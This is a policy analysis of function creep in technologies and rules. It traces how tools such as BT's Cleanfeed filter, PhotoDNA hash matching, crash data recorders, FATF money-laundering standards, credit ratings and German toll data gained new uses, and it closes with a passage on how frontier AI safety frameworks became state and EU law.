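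### Cleanfeed and the Newzbin2 order

BT, Britain's largest internet provider, began blocking web pages with child abuse images on 21 June 2004, according to EDRi's *Euro ISPA warns against BT web block-list* (2004). The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British non-profit that takes reports of such images, supplied a list of addresses. The High Court judgment *Cartier International AG & Ors v British Sky Broadcasting Ltd & Ors* (Arnold, 2014) describes how BT's filter, Cleanfeed, checked customers' requests against the list in two stages. Cleanfeed first picked out requests to servers that hosted a listed page, then compared only those requests' full web addresses with the list. BT could therefore block one page without blocking every other site on the same server.

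Hardly anyone objected to the filter's purpose, but some people saw early on that it could be used to block other material. Edwards (2006), in *From child porn to China, in one Cleanfeed*, warned that no safeguard stopped the government from having such material added to a list that the public could not see. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, had hinted that it would legislate if any broadband provider was not blocking the IWF's list by the end of 2007. It had also considered asking providers to block sites that "glorified terrorism", even before glorifying terrorism was a crime. Legislation could have made the existing use compulsory, while blocking terrorism sites would have added a new use.

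BT believed it could prevent this. McIntyre (2011), in *Newzbin2*, quotes a BT director who said in 2004 that if pressure to extend Cleanfeed became too great, the company "would simply cancel the project". But switching off the filter to avoid a copyright dispute would have been hard to justify. When BT counted attempts to reach blocked images in 2015, it found an average of 36,738 a day, according to IICSA, Britain's public inquiry into child sexual abuse.

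The copyright dispute, in 2011, concerned Newzbin, a website that helped people find pirated films. After a court ordered its operator to stop infringing copyright, an almost identical site, Newzbin2, appeared at the same address, run by unknown people who seemed to be abroad. SCL's *Online Copyright Infringement* (2011) describes how six Hollywood studios then asked the High Court to make BT block it, as a test case for orders against other providers. They relied on the court's power, in British law since 2003, to issue an injunction against a service provider that knows someone is using its service to infringe copyright. A film industry representative said the studios chose BT because it was the largest provider and already had Cleanfeed.

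Arnold granted the order on 28 July 2011. BT had objected that it would amount to general monitoring of customers, which EU law prohibited, and that the law did not provide a clear enough basis for restricting free expression. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, he answered that blocking one site did not require general monitoring and that BT could have foreseen such an order from the existing law. He also found the order clear and precise because it "merely requires BT to implement an existing technical solution". BT accepted that this was feasible and did not claim it would cost too much.

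McIntyre argues that by adopting Cleanfeed, BT lost two possible defences: that there was no clear legal basis for imposing a blocking system, and that its obligations would be unclear. He also predicts that the case will undermine other voluntary efforts to block child abuse images, by showing how easily copyright owners can repurpose them. That risk is probably the most practical objection to the ruling, since it applies even if blocking pirated films is a good idea.

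The final order, reproduced in SCL's *Newzbin Block* (2011), gave BT 14 days to comply and confirmed that using Cleanfeed would be enough. BT could suspend Cleanfeed temporarily without breaching the order if the studios consented in writing. BT had expected to be able to cancel the project at will, but now it needed either the studios' permission or another way to block the site.

BT also had to pay for the blocking. It estimated the cost at about £5,000 initially and £100 for each later update, according to ISPreview's *Court gives UK ISP BT 14 days* (2011). Arnold reasoned that BT profited from a service that people used to infringe copyright, so it could treat the expense as a cost of doing business.

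The order made Cleanfeed's new use mandatory from the start, while its original use, blocking child abuse images, was still voluntary.

### The extension to trade marks

Film companies, record companies and football's Premier League obtained similar orders over the next three years. In 2014 Richemont, which owns Cartier and Montblanc, asked for orders blocking six websites that sold counterfeit goods. Parliament had never given courts a specific power to block websites over trade marks, but Arnold held that the court's general power to grant injunctions was enough. He observed that providers had bought much of their blocking technology for other purposes, particularly to block child abuse images and offer parental controls, so each further order would cost them relatively little.

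Once a filter exists, adding one more block is always cheap, so that reasoning could justify almost any single extension. The providers therefore asked Arnold to consider the combined cost of all the orders that might follow, and he agreed that he should. Richemont had already confirmed about 46,000 infringing websites. At BT's 2011 estimate of £5,000 each, blocking them all would have cost BT about £230 million, though automation would presumably have reduced this.

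Arnold granted the orders "after some hesitation" and added safeguards that the copyright orders lacked. The trade mark orders would expire after a set period, provisionally two years, unless the providers agreed to continue them or the court renewed them. Customers could also ask the court to lift a block.

Customers might need this right because providers had already blocked sites by mistake. In August 2013, BT and Virgin Media blocked the website of *Radio Times*, a television listings magazine, for about four days after an apparent error in a notice from the Premier League. Under the orders, providers relied on copyright owners to identify the right addresses, and these owners, unlike the IWF, had a commercial interest in the sites they listed.

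There is some evidence that blocking worked. An expert witness for Richemont compared visits to pirate video sites in Britain and elsewhere between January 2013 and May 2014:

| | Britain | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|
| Sites blocked in Britain | −71% | +28% |
| Other pirate video sites | +146% | +68% |
| All these sites together | +11% | +51% |

Many British users evidently moved to sites that were not blocked, but total use grew much more slowly than in other countries. The witness worked for a company that tracked pirate sites for film studios, and other differences between the countries could explain part of the gap. Still, the figures support Arnold's conclusion that blocking was "reasonably effective".

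The other main defence of these extensions is that a court is involved. The Independent's *Outlook* welcomed the Newzbin2 ruling for helping to prevent internet providers from becoming "copyright cops". A judge hears objections and publishes reasons, but a film studio and an internet provider would not have to do either if they made a private deal.

The UK Supreme Court's *Cartier International AG and others (Respondents) v British Telecommunications Plc and another* (2018) reversed the rule on who pays for blocking orders, holding that trade mark owners should reimburse providers for the reasonable costs of carrying them out. The providers were legally innocent, and the owners were protecting their own commercial interests. Claimants therefore have a reason to consider whether a block is worth its cost, which is a useful check on a system that is cheap to extend.

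In May 2026, film companies gained a more flexible type of blocking order. According to ISPreview's *Rights Holders Gain More Control to Block UK Access* (2026), they can have more pirate services blocked without applying to the court each time, if the services meet set criteria. The purpose is still to protect copyright, so this is closer to what Naarttijärvi calls a safeguard rollback than to function creep. But the order also adds some safeguards, because it lasts six months unless extended and the companies must report to the court on how they have used it.

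Under Koops's definition, the Newzbin2 order alone is a doubtful example of function creep, because lawyers openly argued over the new use. The whole series of orders is a better example. In 2010 Parliament had passed a separate law on blocking copyright-infringing websites, but on 3 August 2011, six days after the Newzbin2 judgment, the government announced that it would not bring the law into force. Judges approved most later copyright orders on written submissions, without a hearing, and providers did not oppose them. Legislators never debated the system that these orders together created.

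Not every provider reused its child abuse filter for copyright orders. In 2014 TalkTalk still used its original filter only for the IWF's list, and carried out copyright orders with equipment it had bought for parental controls. Sky had spent a six-figure sum on a separate system just for copyright orders. Cleanfeed had made the first order easier to obtain, but once courts were issuing such orders regularly, providers were willing to build new systems to comply.

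### PhotoDNA and shared terrorist content databases

Cleanfeed blocked addresses, so it could not recognise an image that someone had copied to a new site. Hash matching can find such copies by comparing a file's digital fingerprint, or hash, with those of known material. Microsoft launched the best-known system, PhotoDNA, in December 2009, after developing it with Hany Farid, a computer scientist then at Dartmouth College (Microsoft, 2009).

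PhotoDNA converts an image to greyscale, divides it into a grid and calculates a number for each square (Microsoft, 2015). These numbers form the image's hash. Resizing a photograph or slightly changing its colours has little effect on the hash, so the software can recognise an altered copy. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American non-profit, supplied hashes of known child abuse images, and companies checked the pictures on their services against them.

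Farid later explained that the developers had limited PhotoDNA to known images because finding all abuse images was not technically feasible. They hoped it would be the start of a wider set of tools, and they never promised to keep the restriction.

Microsoft spent millions of dollars on PhotoDNA but donated it to NCMEC, which offered it to other companies free of charge, according to The Dartmouth's *Facebook chooses Farid's photo recognition tool* (2011). A 2015 update made detection up to 20 times faster.

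The calculation is not specific to child abuse images, so a company can find other images by using a different list of hashes. In December 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a shared database of hashes for terrorist images and videos. European governments had been pressing them to remove such material faster, but no law required the database. The companies extended hash matching to a new purpose themselves, without a voluntary commitment becoming a legal requirement.

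The case for doing so is that people often upload the same terrorist video many times. After a gunman livestreamed his attack on mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019, Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies in 24 hours, which human moderators could not have done alone. It blocked more than 1.2 million of those copies during upload.

Critics object that terrorist content is harder to define. Child abuse images are illegal almost regardless of who shares them, but a terrorist video may also appear in a news report or a human rights group's archive of war crimes. A hash contains no information about that context. The database's scope also grew. At first the companies relied largely on a United Nations list of terrorist groups, but in 2021 their joint organisation decided to add other material, such as attackers' manifestos.

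### Hash matching in British law

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires online services to reduce illegal content, and the communications regulator, Ofcom, recommends measures for doing so in codes of practice. The first codes, which took effect in March 2025, recommended that certain services use hash matching to find known child abuse images. A service can choose another method but must then show that it meets the same legal duties (Figueiredo, *UK intimate image abuse rules sharpen expectations for platforms, search engines*, 2026). This arrangement works much like the presumption of conformity in EU product law.

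Ofcom has since extended the approach. In May 2026 it decided to recommend hash matching for intimate images shared without consent, because the method was effective and some companies already used it (Ofcom, *Statement*, 2026). In September it warned companies that they had only weeks left to put measures in place.

On 16 November the government laid further changes before Parliament. Murray (2026), in *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice*, explains that if neither House objects within 40 days, Ofcom may issue the changes, which would take effect 21 days later. As of 6 December, the changes are still before Parliament. Murray, the responsible minister, describes Ofcom's measures as recommendations, which is more accurate than the claim in the government's press release that pornography sites "must" use the technology.

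These steps differ in whether they add legal force, a new function or both:

| Step | Legal force | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorist content database, 2016 | No legal duty | A new kind of material |
| First British codes, 2025 | Backs a voluntary practice with legal duties | Still known child abuse images |
| Intimate image measure, May 2026 | Backs some companies' voluntary practice with legal duties | A new kind of material for the codes |
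| Terrorist content measure, November 2026 | Would back the 2016 practice with legal duties | Little change |
| Pornography services, November 2026 | Would cover more companies | Still known child abuse images |
| Unidentified abuse images, November 2026 | Would recommend additional technology | Judging new images, as well as recognising known ones |

The last row shows the largest technical change. Hash matching checks whether an image resembles one that people have already identified, while software that looks for new abuse images has to estimate what a picture shows. If that software wrongly flagged one innocent picture in 1,000, a service that checked 100 million innocent pictures a day would flag 100,000 of them. The argument for accepting some errors is that hash matching cannot find newly made images, and a child in a new image may still be in danger.

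The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (2026) quotes the IWF calling hash matching "tried and trusted". The IWF supplies hash lists to companies, so it is not neutral, but PhotoDNA's long use by major services supports its view. Those services have mostly used PhotoDNA to find known child abuse images, so their experience is weaker evidence for using similar methods on terrorist content or unidentified images.

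Ofcom consulted publicly on these measures, so they are poor examples of function creep in Koops's sense. Their combined effect may receive less scrutiny than each individual measure. Ofcom plans another consultation in spring 2027 on using such technology against a wider range of harms.

### The EU dispute over scanning private messages

Companies in the EU need legal permission to scan private messages, even when the scanning is voluntary. EU rules on confidential communications began to cover messaging apps in December 2020, which put existing scanning for child abuse material in doubt. The EU passed a temporary exemption in 2021, let it lapse in April 2026, and adopted a new one in July that lasts until 3 April 2028 (*Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control*, 2026).

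In 2022, the European Commission proposed a permanent law that would have let authorities order companies to scan messages, including end-to-end encrypted ones, which only the sender and recipient can normally read. Critics call the proposal "Chat Control". In November 2025, the EU's member governments dropped the explicit duty to scan from their negotiating position. *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025) quotes opponents who argued that the text would still put pressure on companies to scan "voluntarily".

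According to Meister (2026), in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*, the central disagreement remaining in June was that the governments wanted to let companies voluntarily scan all users, while the European Parliament wanted to require companies to scan, but only suspects. Parliament's version would impose a stronger legal duty but permit less surveillance, so an attempt to limit how scanning is used could also make it compulsory.

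Negotiators failed to agree on private chats at their sixth round of political talks in September, as Rudl (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*. By early December they had provisionally excluded end-to-end encrypted content. They had not settled whether voluntary scanning could cover new abuse images and grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust to abuse them. They also disagreed over whether to limit scanning to specific targets and require a judge's approval. The next round is due on 8 December.

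Supporters of broad scanning can point out that NCMEC receives tens of millions of reports a year, according to Farid, and that it would receive fewer if companies stopped looking. Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the proposal, objects in *Chat Control 2.0 Trilogue Update* (2026) that it would permanently legalise mass scanning of private communications. Supporters cannot answer this objection by citing the number of reports, because that number does not measure how many reports led police to a child in danger or how many innocent people's messages companies had to scan to produce them.

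### Event data recorders in cars

An airbag's control unit measures how quickly a car is slowing down and determines within a fraction of a second whether to inflate the bag. Carmakers began saving some of these measurements to find out why an airbag had or had not inflated. By the mid-1990s, General Motors' units could store how much a car's speed changed during a crash. Around 1999 the company added about five seconds of data from before the crash, including speed, throttle position and whether the driver was braking. Much of this information was already available from the car's other electronics, so storing it cost the company little money.

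In 2000 Vetronix began selling equipment that let investigators outside the car industry read data from cars' crash recorders. Lawyers soon used the data in court. In *Bachman v. General Motors* (2002), an Illinois appeals court let General Motors use recorder data against a driver who claimed her airbag had inflated before her crash. This use was close to the recorder's original purpose. Three years later, in *Matos v. State*, a Florida appeals court upheld the use of recorder data to help convict a driver of killing two teenagers. The data indicated he had been travelling at more than 100 mph in a 30 mph zone.

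The data already existed and judges applied ordinary rules on evidence, so no court had to order carmakers to extend the system, as the High Court had ordered BT to do. The change is therefore easier to miss than the Newzbin2 order, and it better fits Koops's idea of a transformation that people do not recognise as one. Many drivers did not know that their cars had recorders.

The new use has benefits. Witnesses often misjudge speed, and recorder data can clear a driver as well as incriminate one. It can also implicate the carmaker. In 2007 a Wisconsin state trooper used recorder data from a fatal Chevrolet Cobalt crash to link a faulty ignition switch to airbags that had not inflated. General Motors did not recall the cars until 2014.

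The US safety regulator, NHTSA, issued a rule on crash data recorders in cars in 2006. Installation was optional, but carmakers that installed recorders had to record a standard set of measurements, make a tool for reading them commercially available, and disclose the recorder in the owner's manual. The rule applied to new cars from September 2012. NHTSA wanted better data for crash research, but a standard format also made recorders more useful to police and lawyers.

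In 2012 NHTSA proposed making recorders mandatory. It withdrew the proposal in 2019 because 99.6% of new light vehicles from the 2017 model year already had one, even though no federal rule required it. In December 2024 NHTSA issued a rule lengthening the record of driving before a crash from five seconds to 20. The longer record was meant to help researchers, but it would also give lawyers more evidence.

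Privacy rules came later. In 2015 Congress made recorder data the property of the car's owner or lessee, and barred others from retrieving it without consent or a court's authorisation, with exceptions for purposes such as safety research. In *State v. Worsham* (2017), the Florida appeals court that had decided *Matos* ruled that police generally need a warrant to download the data. These safeguards still allow the data to be used in lawsuits and prosecutions.

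The EU limited the recorder's function more tightly when it made recorders mandatory. Under a 2019 regulation, new models of cars and vans needed one from July 2022, and all new cars and vans from July 2024. Drivers cannot switch the recorder off, but it must not store the last four digits of the vehicle's identification number or anything else that could identify the vehicle or its owner. National authorities may receive the data only for accident research and analysis, which includes approving vehicle parts.

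Anonymous records make it much harder to build a database of how particular people drive. They protect people less once the police have seized their car, because an investigator who connects a data reader to a wrecked car knows whose car it is. Whether prosecutors can use the data depends on how courts interpret "accident research and analysis" and on each country's rules of evidence.

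## How the scope of rules expands, and when

A rule can take on new purposes even when nobody reuses a filter or a recorder. Officials with a new problem often find it easier to add a clause to an existing rule, or borrow a definition from it, than to write a new law. Koops lists two concepts related to function creep that fit this pattern well: policy spillovers, in which a measure in one field leads to measures in others, and ratchet effects, in which a change is easier to make than to undo.

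### Money-laundering rules and country lists

The G7 governments set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989. It writes recommendations for countries to put into their own laws. The original forty, from 1990, were about drug money. Countries were to make laundering it a crime, and to have banks identify customers, keep records and watch for suspicious transactions.

The scope then grew in stages. A 1996 revision went "well beyond drug-money laundering" (FATF, 2025). In October 2001, a month after the September 11 attacks, FATF began to address terrorist financing and soon issued eight special recommendations on it. The 2012 version added the financing of weapons of mass destruction. In 2019, with support from the G20 group of large economies, FATF set standards for crypto-assets.

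Each step looked modest because a bank that already checks its customers for one purpose can check them for another at little extra cost. But money laundering makes the proceeds of crime look legal, while terrorist financing may use legal income, such as a salary, to pay for a crime. Checks designed to find criminal proceeds had little to find in the September 11 hijackers' accounts. The hijackers spent roughly $400,000 to $500,000, some of it through ordinary American bank accounts, and no bank reported them as suspicious before the attacks.

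The recommendations are not a treaty, and FATF (2012) lets countries implement them in ways that suit their circumstances. The FATF made them hard to refuse by publishing lists of countries that fell short. In June 2000 it named 15 "non-cooperative" countries and territories, none of which were members with a vote on the recommendations. Russia, which was on that list, passed a money-laundering law in August 2001 and was removed in October 2002.

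The current system works roughly like this:

1. Assessors review a country's laws and how well it enforces them.
2. If they find serious gaps, the FATF may put the country on its "grey list" and agree a plan with deadlines.
3. If the failings are worse, the country can go on the "black list", and the FATF asks other countries to make their banks apply extra checks or restrict business.
4. Foreign banks see the listing and may charge more or close accounts, so the country loses money although nobody has fined it.

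Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduced the capital flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP. The effect is hard to measure because listed countries often have other problems that deter investors. Sygna, which sells compliance tools to crypto businesses, describes blacklisting in *What are the FATF’s 40+9 Recommendations and Standards?* as a quick way of "getting ostracized from international trade". That description fits North Korea much better than South Africa or Turkey, which kept trading while grey-listed.

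The threat of listing applies to whatever the recommendations contain at the time. Governments that gave in to it over drug money later faced the same threat over crypto exchanges, so the FATF did not need a new way to enforce the new rules. According to FATF (2019), a UN Security Council resolution that year turned one of the organisation's principles on terrorist financing into binding international law. The same publication welcomes the decision to make the FATF's mandate open-ended. Members had previously renewed the mandate for fixed terms, which gave them a regular occasion to reconsider the organisation's purpose.

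The FATF announced every extension, so no single one was imperceptible in Koops's sense. National debate was weaker, because a parliament that must pass a bill to get its country off a list isn't really free to reject the new purpose. Some governments also went beyond what the FATF had asked. In 2001 the FATF recommended that countries stop terrorists from misusing charities, and several governments cited this recommendation when they restricted charities that criticised them. The FATF narrowed the recommendation in 2016 and again in 2023.

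### Credit ratings in American financial rules

John Moody began publishing letter grades for bonds in 1909 to help investors judge how likely distant companies were to default. Regulators began relying on these grades about four decades before 1975, the date many accounts give. *Sowing the Seeds of a Future Crisis* (2021), a history of the 1975 rule, cites a 1936 regulation that limited banks to bonds listed as investment grade in "recognized rating manuals". State insurance regulators and then federal pension regulators imposed similar requirements, according to Competition Policy International.

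The 1936 rule made a rating valuable even to people who thought it was wrong, because banks could no longer buy bonds with low grades. Investors still paid for the ratings and wanted them to be accurate, so a rater with a poor record could lose its customers. Around 1970, raters began charging the companies whose bonds they rated, and these new customers wanted high grades. Financial History (2015) attributes the switch partly to cheap photocopying, which let investors read the manuals without paying. The Cato Institute adds that the raters may have realised that companies could hardly do without a rating.

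In 1975 the SEC extended the use of ratings to broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for themselves and their clients. These firms must hold capital in case their investments lose value, and the new rule let them hold less against highly rated bonds. If the requirement were 7% for highly rated bonds and 15% for others, for example, a firm with $100 million of bonds would need $7 million of capital if all of them were highly rated and $15 million if none were.

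The SEC had to decide whose ratings would count, because a firm could otherwise find a rater that gave everything top marks. It accepted only "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations", which at first meant Moody's, S&P and Fitch. Congressional Research Service (2024) notes that the SEC never defined the term or explained how to qualify, and added only four raters by 2000. The three incumbents therefore had less to fear from a more accurate competitor. *Sowing the Seeds of a Future Crisis* reports that SEC staff had privately worried about how reliable ratings were and who paid for them, and that some wanted to use market prices instead. But the rule attracted little public attention.

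Other regulators then borrowed the SEC's term. By the end of the century, ratings were part of hundreds of rules on securities, pensions, banking, property and insurance, as Reason Foundation's *Unfinished Business* describes. Two of these later uses affected the raters' incentives in different ways:

- In 1991 the SEC tightened limits on how much lower-rated short-term debt money-market funds could hold. The difference between the top grade and the next one could now decide whether a company had access to some of the largest lenders, so companies had more reason to press for a slightly better grade.
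- In 2001 bank regulators tied capital requirements for mortgage-backed securities to their ratings. A bank needed about $4 million of capital for $100 million of ordinary home loans, but only $1.6 million for $100 million of securities rated AAA or AA, even if they were made from similar loans.

Investment banks therefore designed securities that just reached the top grades. If one rater was too strict, they could go to another. A few large banks supplied most of this business, so losing one hurt a rater much more than losing an industrial company. By 2006, rating such securities brought in more than 40% of Moody's revenue. According to the official inquiry into the financial crisis, Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA that year.

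Scholars disagree about how much regulation was to blame. The law professor Frank Partnoy argues that raters were selling a "regulatory license", access to buyers whom the law required to use ratings, so they could prosper even if the ratings contained little information. The economic historian Richard Sylla considers the 1975 rule a minor detail and thinks critics overlook how useful ratings are. The raters' corporate bond grades held up much better in the crisis than their mortgage grades, although both had the same legal privileges, so the privileges alone can't explain the failure. They seem to have done the most damage when combined with new products and a few powerful customers.

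The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required federal agencies to replace their references to credit ratings with other measures of credit risk. The SEC removed ratings from the broker-dealer rule in December 2013, 38 years after introducing them. By then, much of the financial system had come to rely on ratings. The Act did not bind state insurance regulators, and many private investors kept ratings in their own guidelines. In March 2024 the three largest raters still earned 91% of the industry's revenue.

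### German truck tolls and the police

Germany charges trucks for each kilometre they drive on major roads. To do this, the operator, Toll Collect, records number plates, routes and times. Roadside cameras also photograph vehicles to catch drivers who don't pay. The police could use such data to trace a vehicle.

The original law allowed the data to be used only for collecting and enforcing the toll. But in August 2003, a local court in Gummersbach read this restriction narrowly, in light of general rules on criminal investigations, and ordered the seizure of toll data in a case about a stolen truck. The Bundestag, Germany's parliament, responded in 2004 by adding an explicit ban on transmitting, using or seizing the data under any other law. *Zulässigkeit der Verwendung von Daten aus dem Maut-System zur Strafverfolgung* (2005), by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages,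 the parliament's research service, traces the amendment to a suggestion from the federal data protection commissioner.

The ban soon became controversial. In 2005 it kept investigators from using toll data in the case of a driver who had killed someone with his truck. The research service found the ban constitutional in that case, because the data did not appear to be the only way to solve the crime, but suggested that legislators consider allowing the exceptions found in general data protection law. In *Bundesregierung will den gläsernen Autofahrer*, the civil liberties group Humanistische Union reports that the interior minister was drafting a bill to lift the ban, and objects that the Bundestag had approved the toll system only because of the ban. In *Big Brother auf der Autobahn darf nicht Realität werden*, the group discusses a murder in which police knew only that the killer might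 be a truck driver. They would have had to search the toll records of hundreds or even thousands of uninvolved drivers.

The same argument returned after a truck driver fired more than 700 shots at other vehicles, mostly on motorways, between 2008 and 2013. The Federal Criminal Police Office could not use the toll data, so it set up its own number-plate readers and used them to catch him. Its president then called for access to toll data in serious cases. The investigation supports both sides, because police solved the case without the toll data but had to build a second tracking system, and the shootings went on for years.

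Meanwhile the toll itself, which began with motorways and trucks of at least 12 tonnes, expanded to all federal highways in 2018 and most trucks over 3.5 tonnes in 2024. The data also gained some uses. The federal government's 2021 bill, *Entwurf eines Zweiten Gesetzes zur Änderung mautrechtlicher Vorschriften*, clarified that officials could use it for statistics and as evidence in proceedings over unpaid tolls. *Mautnetz und Lkw-Verkehr*, a twice-yearly report by the toll authority BALM and the operator Toll Collect, now uses it to study freight traffic.

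The ban on police use appears to still be in force on 6 December 2026. The latest amendment, set out in *Entwurf eines Vierten Gesetzes zur Änderung mautrechtlicher Vorschriften* (Bundesregierung, 2025), lets drivers pay through a phone app that sends status data to the operator every five to ten minutes. This increases the amount of data, but only for toll purposes. The committee's report on the bill, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Verkehrsausschusses* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2025), records arguments about electric trucks and road funding but no proposal for police access.

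### How long new uses took to appear

The table compares these cases with the internet filter, image-matching software and crash recorders. The gap runs from the first voluntary use to the first clearly new use. For the toll, it starts from the original law.

| Case | First voluntary use | Mandate, if any | First new use | Years between | New use relative to mandate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanfeed | 2004 | 2011, for the new use only | 2011, pirated films | 7 | With |
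| Hash matching | 2009 | 2025, through British codes backed by legal duties | 2016, terrorist content | 7 | Before |
| Event data recorders | Mid-1990s | 2022 in the EU, none in the US | By 2005, criminal convictions | About 10 | Before |
| FATF recommendations | 1990 | From 1991, through EU and national laws | 1996, crimes other than drug offences | 6 | After |
| Credit ratings | 1909 | 1936, for US banks | 1936, bank regulation | 27 | With |
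| German toll data | None | 2002 | 2003, one seizure order, with a ban from 2004 | 1 | After |

Four of the six gaps are between six and ten years. This range is not a forecast for other systems, because most of these cases are famous and the dates depend on what counts as new. For example, counting the use of crash data in a 2002 lawsuit would shorten the recorders' gap by three years.

A system's scope can expand without a legal mandate. Companies began matching terrorist images, and prosecutors began using crash data, when no law required anyone to run the systems involved. A mandate also does not guarantee expansion, since the toll system is compulsory and its data has been closed to the police for more than two decades.

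After the first new use, mandates made it harder to back out. BT could no longer switch off its filter at will, and regulated investors could not ignore ratings they distrusted. Legal force also mattered more for rules than for technology, because a company can find a new use for its software on its own, but an extended rule has little effect unless regulators, courts or, in the FATF's case, foreign banks act on it.

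### Conditions that favour creep

The following conditions are an original synthesis of the cases above, and nobody has tested them on a wider sample.

1. The system or rule can do more than its stated job. Image-matching software works on any picture, and a regulator can put a credit rating into almost any rule about financial risk.
2. The new use adds little cost for those who decide on it. Regulators who cited ratings did not have to assess any bonds themselves.
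3. A few organisations control the system, so a claimant has to persuade or compel only them.
4. An organised group wants the new use and knows whom to ask, as the film studios did with BT.
5. No law confines the system or rule to its original purpose.

Crash recorders fit the third condition poorly, because the data was stored in millions of cars and investigators had to retrieve it one wreck at a time. Credit ratings fit the fourth condition poorly, because no outside group seems to have led a campaign for each new use. Regulators mostly wanted a convenient measure of risk that somebody else would maintain.

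German toll data met the first four conditions but not the fifth, which suggests that purpose limits can work. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because a parliament that cares enough to pass a strict limit is also less likely to repeal it. The wording also mattered. A general clause restricting the data to toll purposes failed its first court test, while the ban that specifically mentioned seizure has lasted. Even an explicit ban works only if officials obey it. In late 2021, police in Mainz obtained data from Luca, a German contact-tracing app, to find witnesses to a fatal fall, although the law allowed the data to be used only for controlling infections. Prosecutors later apologised.

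### When an extension is legitimate law-making

Legislators may reasonably give an existing rule a new purpose instead of writing a new law each time. A Deutscher Bundestag document describes a useful test from German constitutional law for doing this with data. The state may use data for a new purpose only if it could justify collecting the data again, by similarly intrusive means, for that purpose. Suppose the constitution would let police track vehicles to solve a murder but not to collect parking fines. A law could then open existing tracking data to murder detectives, but not to parking officials. It does not count in favour of the new use that the data already exists and is easy to search.

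The test covers one new use at a time, so it can miss the combined effect of several. It also doesn't determine who should decide. A legitimate extension therefore needs at least three other things: a body with the authority to make the change, an open statement that the purpose is new, and safeguards that suit the new purpose as well as the old one.

The extension of the German toll to smaller trucks meets these requirements easily, since the Bundestag voted on it openly and hauliers knew they would have to pay. The FATF's extensions are a less clear case, because governments agreed to them in public but many countries that had to comply took no part in the decision. The SEC had the authority to write its 1975 rule on credit ratings and published the proposal in advance. The later agencies mostly had authority too, but each considered only its own rule. Congress did not order a review of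 all the federal references to ratings together until 2010, after the ratings had failed.

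## Frontier AI safety frameworks: from company policy to state and European law

Frontier AI safety frameworks went from one company's policy to law in about two years. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, the EU published a code requiring them in July 2025, and California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. Legislators copied much of the frameworks' structure, such as capability thresholds and the safeguards linked to them. The American laws left out the promise to stop work on a model if the safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic dropped its own version of that promise in February 2026.

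### The promise to stop

In July 2023 seven companies made eight pledges to the White House, and nine more companies joined over the following year. They promised, among other things, to test models before release, protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and report what their models could and couldn't do. The companies intended to keep these pledges until regulations on the same issues came into force (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*). The first seven companies' pledges applied only to models more powerful than any released at the time, so a company that never built such a model had promised very little.

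The pledges set no capability thresholds. Two months later, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models into "AI Safety Levels", loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous microbes. Each level required certain safeguards. Under the policy, if Anthropic's models advanced faster than it could put those safeguards in place, it would pause training until the safeguards were ready.

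At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies made a similar promise. Each would define the thresholds at which a model's risks became intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below them. The promise barely constrained the companies at the time, because they thought their models were still well short of the thresholds.

| Text | Who sets the thresholds | What a developer must do if its safeguards are inadequate |
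|---|---|---|
| White House pledges, July 2023 | Nobody | Not specified |
| Anthropic's policy, September 2023 | Anthropic | Pause training |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Each company | Not develop or deploy the model |
| EU code, July 2025 | Each company, with the EU's AI Office able to question them | Not proceed until it judges the risk acceptable |
| California, New York and Illinois laws, 2025–26 | Each company | Follow its own framework |

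### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, but it describes these duties only broadly, and a code of practice supplies the detail. Signing the code is voluntary, and signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act, as Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. Providers that don't sign must show compliance another way.

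A signatory to the code must have a safety framework before it puts a model on the market. The framework has to cover four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. It must define risk tiers based on measurable capabilities, with at least one tier that no current model has reached, and include an estimate of when the company's models might reach such a tier. The code also calls for independent outside evaluation of models, with exceptions.

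The code comes closest to turning the promise to stop into law. Signatories agree to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. But they write the criteria for "acceptable" themselves, so the strength of this commitment depends largely on how willing the AI Office is to challenge those criteria. Most leading American developers signed, though Meta refused and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

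### How the American bills lost their strictest duties

Legislatures in California and New York passed bills that would have done more than require disclosure. California's legislature passed the first, SB 1047, in 2024. According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), it would have required developers of the most powerful models to test them, undergo annual outside audits and be able to shut the models down promptly. Eight of the state's members of Congress intervened in the debate, which Pho calls unusual. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it judged models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them.

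Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. In July 2025 Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, used their recommendations to turn a smaller bill, SB 53, into a transparency measure (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that lobbying by technology companies weakened the bill further. The provisions removed included a requirement for annual outside audits starting in 2030.

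New York followed a similar course. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the bill close to SB 53. The changes removed the ban and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares state bills up to June 2026 and finds the same pattern more widely. The strictest bills failed, while modest ones that matched what the industry already did became law.

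### What the laws require

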